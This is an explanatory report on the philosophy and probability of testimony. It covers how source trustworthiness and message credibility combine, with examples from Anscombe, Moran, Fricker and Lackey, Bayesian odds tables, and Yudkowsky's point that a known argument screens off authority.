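# Source Trustworthiness and Message Credibility in Individual and Collective Belief

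## Sources, messages and how the two are judged

Source trustworthiness is how far a hearer can rely on whoever is making a claim. Message credibility is how believable the claim is, apart from who makes it. Hearers judge both whenever someone tells them something. Philosophers, psychologists and communication researchers have studied these judgements, though often under different names.

The two can come apart, which gives four combinations. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, wrote a set of all four for an experiment, around remedies for a severe cough:

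- A clinical nurse specialist recommends lots to drink (trusted source, plausible claim).
- The same nurse recommends valium, a sedative (trusted source, implausible claim).
- A drug addict recommends lots to drink (distrusted source, plausible claim).
- The drug addict recommends valium (distrusted source, implausible claim).

Hearers can easily judge the nurse's advice to take fluids and the addict's advice to take valium, but the mixed cases are harder. A patient who hears the nurse recommend valium might conclude that valium helps with coughs after all, that this nurse is not much good, or a bit of both. The addict's advice to take fluids is good, but it is not obvious that hearing it from the addict gives anyone much reason to believe it.

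### Sources and testimony

A source is the person, institution or system that makes or passes on a claim. A newspaper is a source, and so is the neighbour who repeats what it printed. The message is the claim itself, with any reasons the source gives for it. Testimony is the act of telling an audience that something is so. In everyday English the word mostly refers to statements made in court, but Elizabeth Fricker (2004) explains in *Testimony* that philosophers apply it to beliefs people gain from others' spoken or written reports in any setting.

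Philosophers disagree about how much more the definition should include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes an influential proposal by C. A. J. Coady, on which a statement is testimony only if it is evidence for the claim and the speaker offers it as evidence, the speaker has the competence or credentials to state the claim truly, and the statement bears on an open question and addresses people who need evidence about it. This definition excludes bad testimony. If someone whom everyone knows to be hopeless on the subject announces that humans spontaneously combust all the time, the hearers get no evidence, yet the speaker does seem to have testified. Peter Graham's alternative has a similar structure but requires only that the speaker intend the audience to believe in the speaker's competence. Jennifer Lackey's account is broader still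 and allows for testimony on the hearer's side alone, when a hearer reasonably takes an act of communication to convey something the speaker never intended.

The broad sense is the useful one here. A hearer has to find out, among other things, whether a source is competent, so the definition of a source should not assume competence.

### What makes a source trustworthy

A trustworthy source has to meet two conditions. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, a paper on how people guard against misinformation from others, put it this way: the informant must possess genuine information and must intend to share it. Competence is the possession of accurate information on the matter in hand. Honesty is the intention to share what one takes to be true. (Sperber and colleagues usually say "benevolent" for the second, but they count indifference to the truth as a failure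 of it along with malice, so a bluffer who wishes nobody any harm still falls short.)

A car owner needs a mechanic who is both competent and honest. *The Dimensions of Credibility*, a textbook chapter from University of Minnesota Libraries, points out that an honest mechanic may never have worked on an electric car, while a highly skilled one may "fix" parts that were never broken. Competence doesn't have to come from education, since a passer-by who saw a crash is a competent source on that crash.

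Both qualities vary with the situation. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom one can generally trust on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. She knows just as much then, but her interests are different. Competence also varies by topic. For example, most people's friends are more reliable about their own taste in music than about politics. How far to rely on a source therefore depends on the topic, the audience and the occasion.

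People often don't work all this out, and instead rely on a general impression that they form quickly. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov that Sperber and colleagues describe, participants rated photographs of faces after seeing them either for a tenth of a second or for as long as they liked. The hurried and unhurried ratings of trustworthiness correlated at 0.73, slightly more closely than the ratings of attractiveness did (0.69), even though attractiveness is a property of how someone looks. This suggests that people settle on an impression quickly, but it isn't evidence that the impression is right.

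A single overall grade for a source also misses errors that follow a pattern. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025) describes a politician who has repeatedly defended their own party's disastrous policies and now has to comment on one that succeeded. Most listeners would expect the politician to praise the policy, and in this case the praise would be true. A listener who judged the politician only as "usually wrong" would expect another falsehood. Such bias can be a failure of honesty (deliberate spin) or of competence (sincere but lopsided beliefs), and an outsider often can't tell which.

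### What makes a message credible

Message credibility is how believable a claim is given the hearer's other evidence and any reasons offered for it, leaving aside who says it. Psychologists who study reading use a similar concept, "plausibility". Wertgen and Richter (2020) quote one definition in *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information*: "the degree of fit between a given scenario and prior knowledge". Message credibility is slightly broader, since a good argument can make a claim believable even if it fitted badly with what the hearer knew beforehand.

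Comparing the same message from two sources shows how message credibility differs from source trustworthiness. Suppose a friend who is a highly reliable sports reporter says that the hearer's team won last night, or a stranger in the street says so. The claim is equally plausible in both cases. If the hearer gives the friend's word more weight, that is only because of what the hearer knows about the friend.

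Some messages are believable or unbelievable whoever the source is. Sperber and colleagues observe that a logical proof, a truism, or a statement in French that one can say a few words in French is believable even from an untrustworthy source. A contradiction, or the words "I am mute" spoken aloud, is unbelievable however trustworthy the source.

Nearly everything people tell each other falls between these extremes, and the hearer has to compare the claim with beliefs that may be mistaken. When a drunk in the street reports a white elephant around the corner, the hearer dismisses it. If the hearer guesses from Gil's looks that he is in his early twenties, and Gil says he is 29, the hearer corrects the guess, because Gil ought to know. But if Lucy says that Gil must be in his early thirties, and the hearer has some confidence in both Lucy and the original guess, the hearer has to lower confidence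 in one of them, and the situation doesn't determine which.

### The same words for different things

Psychologists and communication researchers commonly use "source credibility" for what is called source trustworthiness here. Following work by Carl Hovland and colleagues in 1953, they divide it into "expertise" and "trustworthiness", so their "trustworthiness" covers only honesty. When they describe a source as "expert but untrustworthy", they mean a competent liar. In this report, a source that lacks either expertise or honesty is untrustworthy.

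Measures of credibility also often fail to separate the source from the message. In *Believing in Credibility Measures*, Hanimann, Heimann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 181 articles from 1951 to 2018 and found 259 scales for rating credibility: 125 for sources, 74 for messages and 60 for media such as television or newspapers. Only 79 of the articles defined what they were measuring. When the reviewers grouped the scales by the wording of their questions, the largest group contained 75 source scales, 43 message scales and 38 media scales. "Trustworthy" was the most common item, and at least a quarter of the message scales included it. A finding that "source credibility" and "message credibility" rise and fall together may therefore partly reflect researchers asking nearly the same question twice.

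Some scales measure only the credibility of the message. In *Measuring message credibility*, Appelman and Sundar (2016) ask readers how well the adjectives "accurate", "authentic" and "believable" describe a piece of news content, and ask nothing about the writer.

### Combining the two in numbers

Probability theory can combine the two judgements precisely, using a prior and a likelihood ratio. The prior is the probability the hearer assigns to the claim before hearing the report. It roughly corresponds to message credibility, though reasons that come with the message count as further evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the report is if the claim is true than if it is false, and it depends on the source.

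Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, introduce the likelihood ratio with a pregnancy test. The makers try the test on many women and measure how often it is positive for those who are pregnant (the hit rate) and for those who are not (the false positive rate). The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false positive rate. In principle, a human source also has a likelihood ratio, which is how often the source asserts claims of a given kind when they are true divided by how often it asserts them when they are false.

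Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, then takes a very simple form if one works in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the posterior odds are the odds after the report.

A source that is right 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, asserts true claims with probability 0.8 and false ones with probability 0.2, so its likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. If a hearer gives the claim a probability of 0.5 before the source asserts it, the prior odds are 1 and the posterior odds are 4, which is a probability of 4/5, or 0.80. If another hearer starts at 0.1, the prior odds are 1/9 and the posterior odds are 4/9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 0.31. The second hearer is right to still think the claim more likely false than true,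 even though the source and its report are the same in both cases.

If a source is equally accurate about true and false claims, its word makes a claim more likely true than false only if its accuracy exceeds one minus the claim's prior probability. For a claim with a prior of 0.1, the source must be right more than 90% of the time, and for a claim with a prior of 0.01, more than 99% of the time. This arithmetic underlies the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* treats as something any reasonable logic of evidence should reflect.

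The limiting cases also fit. A truism has a prior of 1, so no report can change it. When someone says "I am mute" aloud, the likelihood ratio is zero whoever is speaking, because there is no chance of hearing a mute person say it.

"Right 80% of the time" has to hold separately for true claims and false claims, because a source can be right that often overall without providing any evidence. Suppose four in five melons at a market stall are ripe, and the stallholder says that every melon is ripe. The stallholder is right 80% of the time, but the hit rate and the false positive rate are both 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the assurance gives a buyer no evidence that any particular melon is ripe.

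The single figure also combines competence and honesty. An honest source whose beliefs are right 80% of the time is as likely to say something true as a better-informed source whose beliefs are right 90% of the time but who lies one time in eight, at random, by asserting the opposite of what it believes. The second source says something true when it is right and candid (0.9 × 0.875) or wrong and lying (0.1 × 0.125), which adds up to 0.8. Both sources have a likelihood ratio of 4, so they are interchangeable for someone who only wants to know whether the claim is true. The difference matters to someone who wants better reports in future, because more information would help the honest source but would not stop the other from lying.

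A hearer can get a figure like 80% for the pregnancy test by counting results, but a court usually hears a witness speak to one event, once, and so has nothing to count. Hahn and colleagues discuss two alternatives. One is to assume that an unknown source is modestly accurate. They use 66%, on the ground that nobody would bother to communicate if people were not right more often than wrong. The other is to let the plausibility of what the source says affect how far one trusts it, in which case the two quantities in the formula are no longer separate.

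Several sources can support a claim more strongly than one can if their reports are independent, meaning that their errors are unrelated given the truth of the matter. Two good witnesses will mostly agree just by both being right, so agreement alone doesn't show dependence. Sources can fail to be independent even if they don't influence one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who have never met may rely on the same misleading evidence or the same faulty method, so that an error by one makes errors by the others more likely. When reports are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two sources that are each right 80% of the time give a combined ratio of 16, which is enough to raise the probability of a claim from 0.1 to 0.64. If the second source is only repeating the first, the ratio stays at 4 and the probability should rise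 only to 0.31.

| Prior | After one report | After two independent reports | After one report and a copy of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

All of this assumes that the hearer already has a sensible prior, a fair estimate of the source, and some idea of which reports are copies. Real hearers have to work these out as they go, often using one to guess at another, and then pass their conclusions on to people doing the same. This raises the questions of how a hearer should combine a judgement of the source with a judgement of the message, and what happens to groups whose members combine them badly.

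## Believing a speaker and believing a statement

In the odds formula, a source's word counts only through its likelihood ratio, and it makes no difference why the source's statements tend to be true. In "What Is It to Believe Someone?" (1979), the British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe argued that believing a person is different from believing what the person says, which suggests that the formula leaves something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* describes two ways to believe a statement without believing the speaker. The hearer may already have believed the statement, or may think that the speaker is trying to deceive but is also misinformed.

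### The mistaken deceiver

Suppose a driver asks a villager whether the mountain road is open. The villager can see a flag that the driver can't, which is red when the road is closed and green when it is open. He has the colours the wrong way round, and he also wants to mislead her. Today the flag is red, so he concludes that the road is open and tells her that it is closed. The driver knows about both the confusion and the malice, so she works out that the mistake and the lie cancel out, and she turns back. She believes that the road is closed because he said so, and would have driven on if he had said "open", but she doesn't believe him. Spica (2015) notes in *Crer em alguém* that when a hearer knows the speaker doesn't believe his own words, Anscombe allows talk of "believing him" only in a comical sense.

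The villager's word can be good evidence even if he is neither competent nor honest, and so untrustworthy by any ordinary standard. Suppose that he misreads the flag nine times in ten and, independently, lies nine times in ten. He then says something true when he is wrong and lying (0.9 × 0.9) or right and candid (0.1 × 0.1), a total probability of 0.82. His likelihood ratio is 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6, slightly higher than the ratio of 4 for an honest source who is right 80% of the time.

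The driver doesn't rely on the villager, because she reaches her own judgement and uses his words as one of her clues. Anscombe's own example of relying on someone, which Spica quotes, is a witness who believes that a man is dead because the doctor said so. When asked for their own judgement, the witness replies that they have no opinion of their own and believe the doctor.

People care about this difference when they are the ones speaking. Anscombe wrote, "It is an insult and it may be an injury not to be believed." The villager has no grounds to complain, but an honest person would if they learned that a friend had accepted their statement only after calculating that their errors probably cancelled out.

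### Taking responsibility for a statement

Richard Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), builds a theory of testimony on cases in which the hearer does believe the speaker. He argues that a speaker who tells someone something gives them a reason to believe it that is different in kind from ordinary evidence. Philosophers call this the assurance view. One can set out the argument in five steps:

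1. Evidence supports a claim whatever anyone intends. A fingerprint in an ice cream shop is evidence that its owner was there, even if the owner would rather nobody knew.
2. A speaker who tells a hearer something intends the hearer to gain a reason to believe it, and to gain that reason by recognising this very intention.
3. By doing this openly, the speaker takes responsibility for the truth of the statement. Nobody can do that by accident.
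4. The hearer therefore has a reason that exists only because the speaker chose to give it.
5. Since evidence doesn't depend on anyone's choosing to give it, this reason is not evidence.

Peter Graham illustrates the contrast in his Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*. A guest can learn that there is beer in the fridge by watching the host go to fetch another, or by hearing the host say so. Only in the second case has the host taken responsibility for the claim. If the fridge turns out to be empty, the guest who was told can complain, while the guest who only watched has made a bad inference. Edward Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005) similarly treats telling someone something as inviting them to trust, and holds that the speaker thereby takes on part of the hearer's responsibility for the belief.

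This explains the case of the driver and the villager well. The villager offers an assurance, but the driver turns it down and treats his words as evidence, as she would a fingerprint.

One objection is that a swindler can take responsibility for a statement as solemnly as an honest person can. An assurance seems to support belief only if the speaker is reliable, and in that case the reliability appears to provide all the support. Moran replies, as Schmitt explains in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, that the assurance makes the speaker's words a reason for belief. Whether the reason is a good one then depends on background conditions, such as whether the speaker is sincere and has taken proper care over the belief. These conditions matter only once the speaker has made an assertion. An actor may be sincere and well informed in private life, for example, but that is no reason to believe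 the lines he speaks on stage.

The reply explains why reliability isn't enough, but it puts everything that should raise or lower the hearer's confidence among the background conditions. Moran compares assuring with promising, and Schmitt argues that the comparison fails here. A careless promise to weed a garden still binds the person who made it, so the owner has a good reason to rely on it. But a careless assurance that it rained in Portland gives the hearer no good reason to believe that it did.

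In Jennifer Lackey's objection, a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn, whom neither of you has noticed, eavesdrops. She knows as much about your friend as you do and is just as good at judging what people say. Your friend gave an assurance only to you, but it is hard to see how that could make your belief any better founded than hers. Graham also objects to the terminology, because many philosophers use "reason to believe" and "evidence" interchangeably, and for them an assurance is a distinctive kind of evidence.

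Lackey seems to be right if the question is how likely the shop is to be open. Assurances can still matter indirectly, since a speaker who will have to answer for a mistake has a motive to avoid making one, but Evelyn can take that into account as well as anybody. However, she has no right to complain to the speaker if the shop is shut. The assurance view explains that right more convincingly than it explains how much to believe.

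### Whether trust needs reasons

Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker trustworthy before believing what the speaker says. On this view, believing testimony well is a matter of using perception, memory and inference well. Anti-reductionists hold that a hearer may accept what a speaker says unless there is some reason for doubt.

David Hume, who is better known for his argument against believing reports of miracles, is the classic reductionist. He wrote that our confidence in testimony comes only from observing that witnesses' reports usually fit the facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* puts the inference roughly like this:

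1. This speaker is telling me something.
2. This speaker, or people like this speaker, have generally been reliable about such things.
3. So the speaker is probably reliable now.
4. So what the speaker is telling me is probably true.

Few philosophers now accept Hume's position in full. Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, defends a more modest one. She argues as follows:

1. In the normal case, an assertion is true if the speaker is sincere and the belief that the speaker expresses is true. (A note sets aside "freak cases" in which a would-be deceiver happens to be mistaken, so Anscombe's deceiver doesn't count against this.)
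2. Lies and honest mistakes are both perfectly possible, and on some subjects false statements are common.
3. If a significant share of things of some kind lack a property, one should not infer that a particular thing has the property merely because it is of that kind.
4. So a hearer should not infer that a statement is true merely because somebody asserted it. The hearer has to make some assessment of the speaker.

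The main argument on the other side, which Fricker finds implicit in Coady's early work, starts from how much people know through others:

1. People often gain knowledge through testimony.
2. Hearers can't, in general, confirm independently that a speaker is trustworthy.
3. So people can gain knowledge through testimony only if they have a right to trust speakers without such confirmation.
4. So they have that right.

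Much of the argument depends on the second premise. Someone who tries to check whether people generally tell the truth will soon be using one person's word to check another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of relying on Bill to confirm what Alice said, on Carly to vouch for Bill, and then on either Alice again or a fourth person to vouch for Carly. People have only others' word even for how old they are, as one of the Gifford Lectures, a series given at Scottish universities, points out. Anscombe compared what we learn from others to the fat in a steak, which mostly runs in streaks through the meat rather than forming a rim that can be cut off.

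Fricker accepts that it is hopeless to try to confirm testimony as a whole without relying on testimony, but replies that a hearer only needs grounds for thinking that this speaker is trustworthy about this statement. The hearer can often get those grounds without taking the speaker's word for anything. For example, a friend who says he has a new puppy may have a long record of being right about his pets, and the hearer can go and look. The second premise is true of testimony as a whole, but the argument needs it to be true of individual speakers, and it often isn't. The argument therefore fails as it stands, though there may still be a right to trust on some other basis.

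Thomas Reid, an anti-reductionist and contemporary of Hume, thought that people are naturally inclined both to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. He argued that if the second inclination came from reasoning and experience, it would grow as they grow. But it is strongest in childhood, and experience restrains it. Reid concluded that it is a gift of nature, and that the beliefs it produces need no more support from inference than those of the senses do. The observation about children is evidence of where trust comes from, but not of whether it is well placed. To show that it is, Reid needs the further claim that the natural inclination is reliable.

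Coady argues that wherever people can understand testimony, much of it must be true. An observer can learn what a community's words mean only by matching its reports to circumstances, which would be impossible if the reports were generally false. Fricker replies that a language could survive a good deal of lying and error. Even if Coady is right, a particular person could still lie often, and hearers have to decide whether to believe particular people.

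Tyler Burge argues that a hearer may accept an intelligible statement unless there are stronger reasons against it, because an intelligible message is a sign that it comes from a rational being, and reason is a guide to truth. He calls this right to accept statements an "entitlement", which people can have without being aware of it, and reserves "justification" for those who are aware. The weak point is the step from rationality to truth, since it can be rational to lie.

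### A stranger and a child

Suppose a traveller in an unfamiliar country asks a stranger in the street for directions to a hotel, and the stranger says it is three blocks down the road. Most people would say that the traveller can reasonably believe this. Anti-reductionists can readily agree. Reductionists have more trouble agreeing, because the traveller knows almost nothing about the stranger and little about whether people there tend to answer such questions honestly.

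One reductionist answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Tim Kenyon, is that the setting itself supplies evidence. Fricker adds what she calls default positions. While assessing a speaker, the hearer may assume that the speaker is sincere, as long as the hearer watches for signs of deceit and finds none. The hearer may assume competence in the same way, but only on subjects about which nearly everybody is right, such as their own name, what they had for breakfast or a familiar object in front of them. Fricker doesn't mention directions, and people do get them wrong. So the traveller presumably needs a little more evidence, such as signs that the stranger lives nearby, and should notice anything suggesting that the stranger doesn't know the way.

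This is much less demanding than it sounds. Fricker says that nobody has to vet strangers as a security service would. The monitoring is mostly unconscious, and it is enough that the hearer would notice signs of untrustworthiness if there were any. A hearer who can only say "Well, she seemed perfectly normal" has still done some checking. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson argue that anti-reductionists can also require hearers to be sensitive to such signs. If they are right, the two sides differ very little over the traveller, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this part of the dispute may be largely about who can use the label "anti-reductionist".

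Reductionists and anti-reductionists differ more when the hearer has no evidence either way. Lackey imagines that aliens drop what looks like a diary in English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the diary, but also has no reason to think that the marks are English or that the aliens aren't writing fiction. Lackey concludes that believing the diary would be irrational. Some anti-reductionists don't share this intuition. Christopher Green answers with a parallel case about vision, in which somebody suddenly in a strange room sees objects through what looks like a window and has no reason to think it isn't a screen. If that person may believe their eyes, he argues, it isn't clear why the finder needs more reason to believe the diary. The parallel is imperfect because the person in the room has a lifetime of experience with windows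 and the finder has none with aliens, but a reductionist who makes this objection is already appealing to evidence from experience in both cases.

Young children are a more serious problem for reductionists. A three-year-old whose parents say that whales are not fish hasn't lived long enough to check many of their statements. If learning from a speaker requires positive reasons to believe them, the child can't learn this from the parents. Fricker describes children at some early stage as "simple trusters", who believe whatever a speaker asserts because they can't yet conceive that it might be false. She grants that her theory may seem too demanding here, but suggests that the trouble may lie in her assumption that anyone who knows something must be able to defend it. In later work she exempted developing children from the requirement for positive reasons but kept it for adults.

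Anti-reductionists can easily say that the child is entitled to believe the parents. But the child would have believed them just as readily if they had said that whales are fish. So if the child knows something about whales, that is because the parents were accurate, not because of anything the child did. The assurance view fits this case badly. Hinchman's definition requires the hearer to recognise that the speaker intends the hearer to recognise an intention, and developmental psychologists find that children typically can't handle thoughts that complex until they are about five or six.

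The two cases support different conclusions because a belief can be assessed by whether the hearer behaved responsibly and by whether it came from a reliable source. Lackey's own theory requires the hearer to have some positive reasons, though much weaker ones than reductionists usually demand, and the speaker to be reliable in fact. It is hard to say how weak those reasons can be before both an infant and the finder of the diary have them.

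### The teacher who doesn't believe her lesson

A speaker may need to believe what she says as well as be reliable. Many philosophers have thought that testimony can only pass on knowledge the speaker already has, much as memory can only preserve what a person once knew. Since nobody knows what they don't believe, a speaker who doesn't believe a statement would have no knowledge of it to pass on.

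In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of Lackey's counterexample, a creationist schoolteacher called Stella has read the textbooks on evolution but doesn't believe them because of her religious commitments. In a biology lesson she nevertheless tells her fourth-grade pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. The pupils seem to come to know this, but Stella doesn't know it, because she doesn't believe it. So hearers can gain knowledge from a speaker who doesn't have it. Lackey concludes that the reliability of the speaker's statements is what matters, and that the speaker's beliefs matter only insofar as they affect those statements.

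In a companion case, the speaker does believe what she says but shouldn't. An optometrist mistakenly tells Persia that eye drops will make her sight unreliable for three hours. She ignores the warning for no good reason, sees a badger in the car park, and mentions it to her friend Fred. Persia shouldn't have trusted her eyes after the warning. But Fred, who hasn't heard about the drops and has good reason to think Persia reliable, seems to learn that there was a badger.

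Defenders of the older view could say that Stella is only a conduit, and that the pupils get their knowledge from the biologists who wrote the textbooks. That is plausible for Stella, but Persia isn't passing on anyone else's knowledge in this way. Anyone who says this also concedes that the pupils can learn from Stella regardless of what she believes.

The case is awkward for Fricker too. She defines a speaker as trustworthy about a statement if the speaker is sincere and competent, and Stella isn't sincere. A pupil who reasoned "she believes this, and she would know" would start from a false premise and still end up with a well-founded true belief. By the usual two-part standard, Stella falls short on honesty about evolution, as the villager does about the road. But the villager's statements are true because two faults happen to cancel, so correcting only one would make him misleading.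 Stella sticks to the textbook, so her statements would stay true if she changed her mind about creationism.

### What the hearer should examine

Edward Craig's *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990) distinguishes an informant, who tells an inquirer something, from a mere source of information, from which the inquirer works something out. A person can be either. A visitor who comes in dripping wet is a source of information about the weather even if she says nothing, and she becomes an informant when she says that it is raining. Craig imagines a simple community whose members need true beliefs and can't find out everything for themselves. They need good informants, who are likely to be right, willing to share what they know, and recognisable to others as likely to be right. Unlike the flag, an informant can also understand what the inquirer is after and volunteer that the road is open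 but icy.

The driver has to know the villager unusually well to use him as a source of information. She needs to know which mistake he makes and which lie he will tell, so general distrust wouldn't be enough. Someone who relies on an honest informant can know much less about them. Anscombe's witness hears from a doctor that the man is dead and doesn't examine the claim any further. A witness who checked the pulse would no longer be simply believing the doctor.

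Reductionists say that the hearer must always examine the source. On Fricker's account, how closely the hearer should look depends partly on the message, because its subject determines whether the hearer can assume by default that the speaker is competent. The hearer needs only ordinary alertness when a stranger says where he works, but needs to know something about the stranger's background before accepting his opinion on a difficult subject. Fricker adds that people rightly check more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences.

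Anti-reductionists say that a hearer need not check the speaker or the statement until something about either raises a doubt. A traveller asking a stranger for directions should think again if the stranger is visibly drunk or if the directions lead into the harbour. For Lackey, the hearer most needs to know what determines the speaker's statements. A parent deciding whether to rely on Stella, Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution, would do better to ask which textbook she follows than what she believes.

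All of these require hearers to have some way to identify reliable speakers, and the signs they use can be poor. Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony* describes the historian Steven Shapin's study of the Royal Society, the scientific academy, in seventeenth-century England. Its members had to decide whose reports of experiments to accept. They generally accepted those of gentlemen, so they were judging sources largely by social rank.

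When a trusted speaker says something incredible, Fricker advises the hearer to assess two sets of evidence separately and then weigh them against each other. The first is the evidence that comes from the speaker's having said it, judged by how trustworthy the hearer already thought the speaker was. The second is all the other evidence for or against the claim. The hearer doesn't lower their estimate of the speaker's trustworthiness merely because the claim is hard to believe. But Fricker also thinks that hearers should look for the best explanation of why the speaker said it. The explanations she lists for a previously reliable friend's report of seeing flying saucers are that the friend has gone crazy, that someone has played an elaborate trick, that the friend is joking, and that there really were flying saucers. It is hard to see how a hearer could choose among these without letting the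 strangeness of the claim affect their estimate of the friend's trustworthiness.

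## When an argument makes its author irrelevant

Most of the speakers discussed so far have only made assertions. Speakers often give reasons as well, and a hearer can examine those without knowing anything about the speaker. A familiar rule of good reasoning is that the hearer should then judge the argument and ignore who is making it. This rule is right under certain conditions, which are stricter than they look.

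### Attacking the person and appealing to authority

Logic textbooks list two ways of breaking the rule as fallacies, meaning arguments that seem better than they are. One is the *ad hominem* argument, which rejects a view because of something about the person who holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives an example of each of its three usual forms:

- Abusive: Thompson's plan for the wetlands must be bad, because last year the police arrested her for hunting without a licence.
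- Circumstantial: industrialists' studies showing that their factories pollute within legal limits must be wrong, because the results suit the industrialists.
- *Tu quoque* ("you too"): a neighbour's advice to exercise is worthless, because she doesn't exercise.

Thompson may still have an excellent plan. The other fallacy, the appeal to authority (*ad verecundiam*), is accepting a view because of who holds it, even though that person has no relevant expertise. Celebrity endorsements are the standard example.

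Early critics of such appeals were mostly concerned with social rank. The *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook of 1662, warned against believing people because of their age, noble birth or graceful manner. In 1690 John Locke discussed the *ad verecundiam*, literally an appeal to modesty. He seems to have meant people too ashamed to contradict someone eminent, rather than people who consult an expert. Jeremy Bentham complained in 1824 that politicians draw attention "from the measure to the man".

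Facts about the speaker are relevant when the hearer has only the speaker's word. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines that you are resting in a parked car with your eyes closed while somebody nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. You open your eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded. This fact about the speaker removes your reason to believe the descriptions.

Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher of argument, treats the personal attack and the appeal to an expert, both supposed fallacies, as a pair. In *Appeals to authority* (Walton, 2012), he describes the first as a way to undermine a speaker's credibility and the second as a way to borrow it. In *Justification of Argument Schemes*, Walton (2005) holds that arguments from expert opinion are often reasonable, though fallible and open to misuse. *On a Razor's Edge* (Walton, 2014) develops his method of accepting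 such an argument provisionally and asking critical questions about it, such as whether the claim falls within the expert's field and whether other experts agree. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, rejects the textbook category of ad hominem fallacy altogether.

Researchers who apply probability theory to everyday arguments reach a similar view. *Bayesian Informal Logic and Fallacy* (Korb, 2004) finds more merit in the traditional fallacies than logicians generally allow. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) shows that a source's reliability and the strength of its evidence combine into a single likelihood ratio. A personal attack is therefore relevant if it mentions something that ought to change that ratio. The blindfold brings the ratio down to 1, which leaves you with whatever you believed about the cars before anyone spoke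 but doesn't show that the descriptions are false. Similarly, the industrialists' profits may justify giving their studies less weight, but not concluding that the factories break the law.

Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that appeals to experts are weak even when the expert is genuine. He cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, and that experts are prone to much the same biases. His objection concerns the size of the likelihood ratio, so it has to be settled field by field. It is a serious objection to relying on many expert forecasts, but hardly to relying on an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse.

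### Screening off

Walton and the Bayesians explain why the source can matter. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, explained when the source stops mattering.

In his example, Arthur hears surprising statements from four people. Barry, a famous geologist, flatly asserts something about rocks, and Arthur gives it a probability of 90%. Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent, asserts something equally surprising about rocks, and Arthur gives it 10%. David makes a surprising statement about physics and explains it in detail, with references, and Arthur gives it 90%. Ernie makes another but supports it with several leaps of faith, and Arthur gives it 10%.

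Arthur then asks Barry and Charles for their arguments, and David and Ernie for their credentials. Barry and Charles each give a full technical case, equally good and with references that check out, so Barry has at most a slight advantage left. David and Ernie turn out to have equal credentials, but David keeps his whole advantage. Someone who fully knows an argument therefore has little left to learn from the speaker's authority, but knowing the authority doesn't remove the desire to hear the argument.

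Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry with a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. When it is on, the pavement has a 90% chance of being slippery. If you know only that it is night, the chance is 9%. The sprinkler "screens off" the night, meaning that once you know the sprinkler is on, learning that it is night leaves the chance at 90%. This is because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler.

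Arguments stand between truth and expert opinion in the same way. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts come to believe it because of those arguments. Hence

P(claim is true | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument).

The truth of the claim and the expert's belief are conditionally independent given the argument. They are related only through the argument, so the relation disappears once the argument is known.

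Suppose there are 1,000 surprising claims about rocks, of which 200 are true. Good arguments exist for 160 of the true claims and 40 of the false ones. An expert endorses 90% of the claims that have a good argument and 10% of those that don't, and has no other evidence about which claims are true.

| What the hearer knows | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
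| The expert endorses the claim | 148 | 112 | 57% |
| There is a good argument | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| There is a good argument and the expert endorses the claim | 144 | 36 | 80% |

If a hearer knows nothing else, the expert's endorsement raises the probability that the claim is true from 20% to 57%. Seeing the argument then raises it to 80%. For a hearer who sees the argument first, the probability is already 80%, and learning the expert's opinion doesn't change it. The endorsement is equally useless to a hearer who knows that there is no good argument. Of the 800 claims without one, 5% are true, and of the 80 among them that the expert endorses, 5% are also true.

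### Where the author matters again

In the table, the hearer can tell for certain whether an argument is good, and the expert knows nothing that the hearer doesn't. Yudkowsky similarly assumes that Arthur can follow all the technical steps and that David and Ernie have given the best explanations they can. He accepts that in practice nobody can completely avoid relying on authority.

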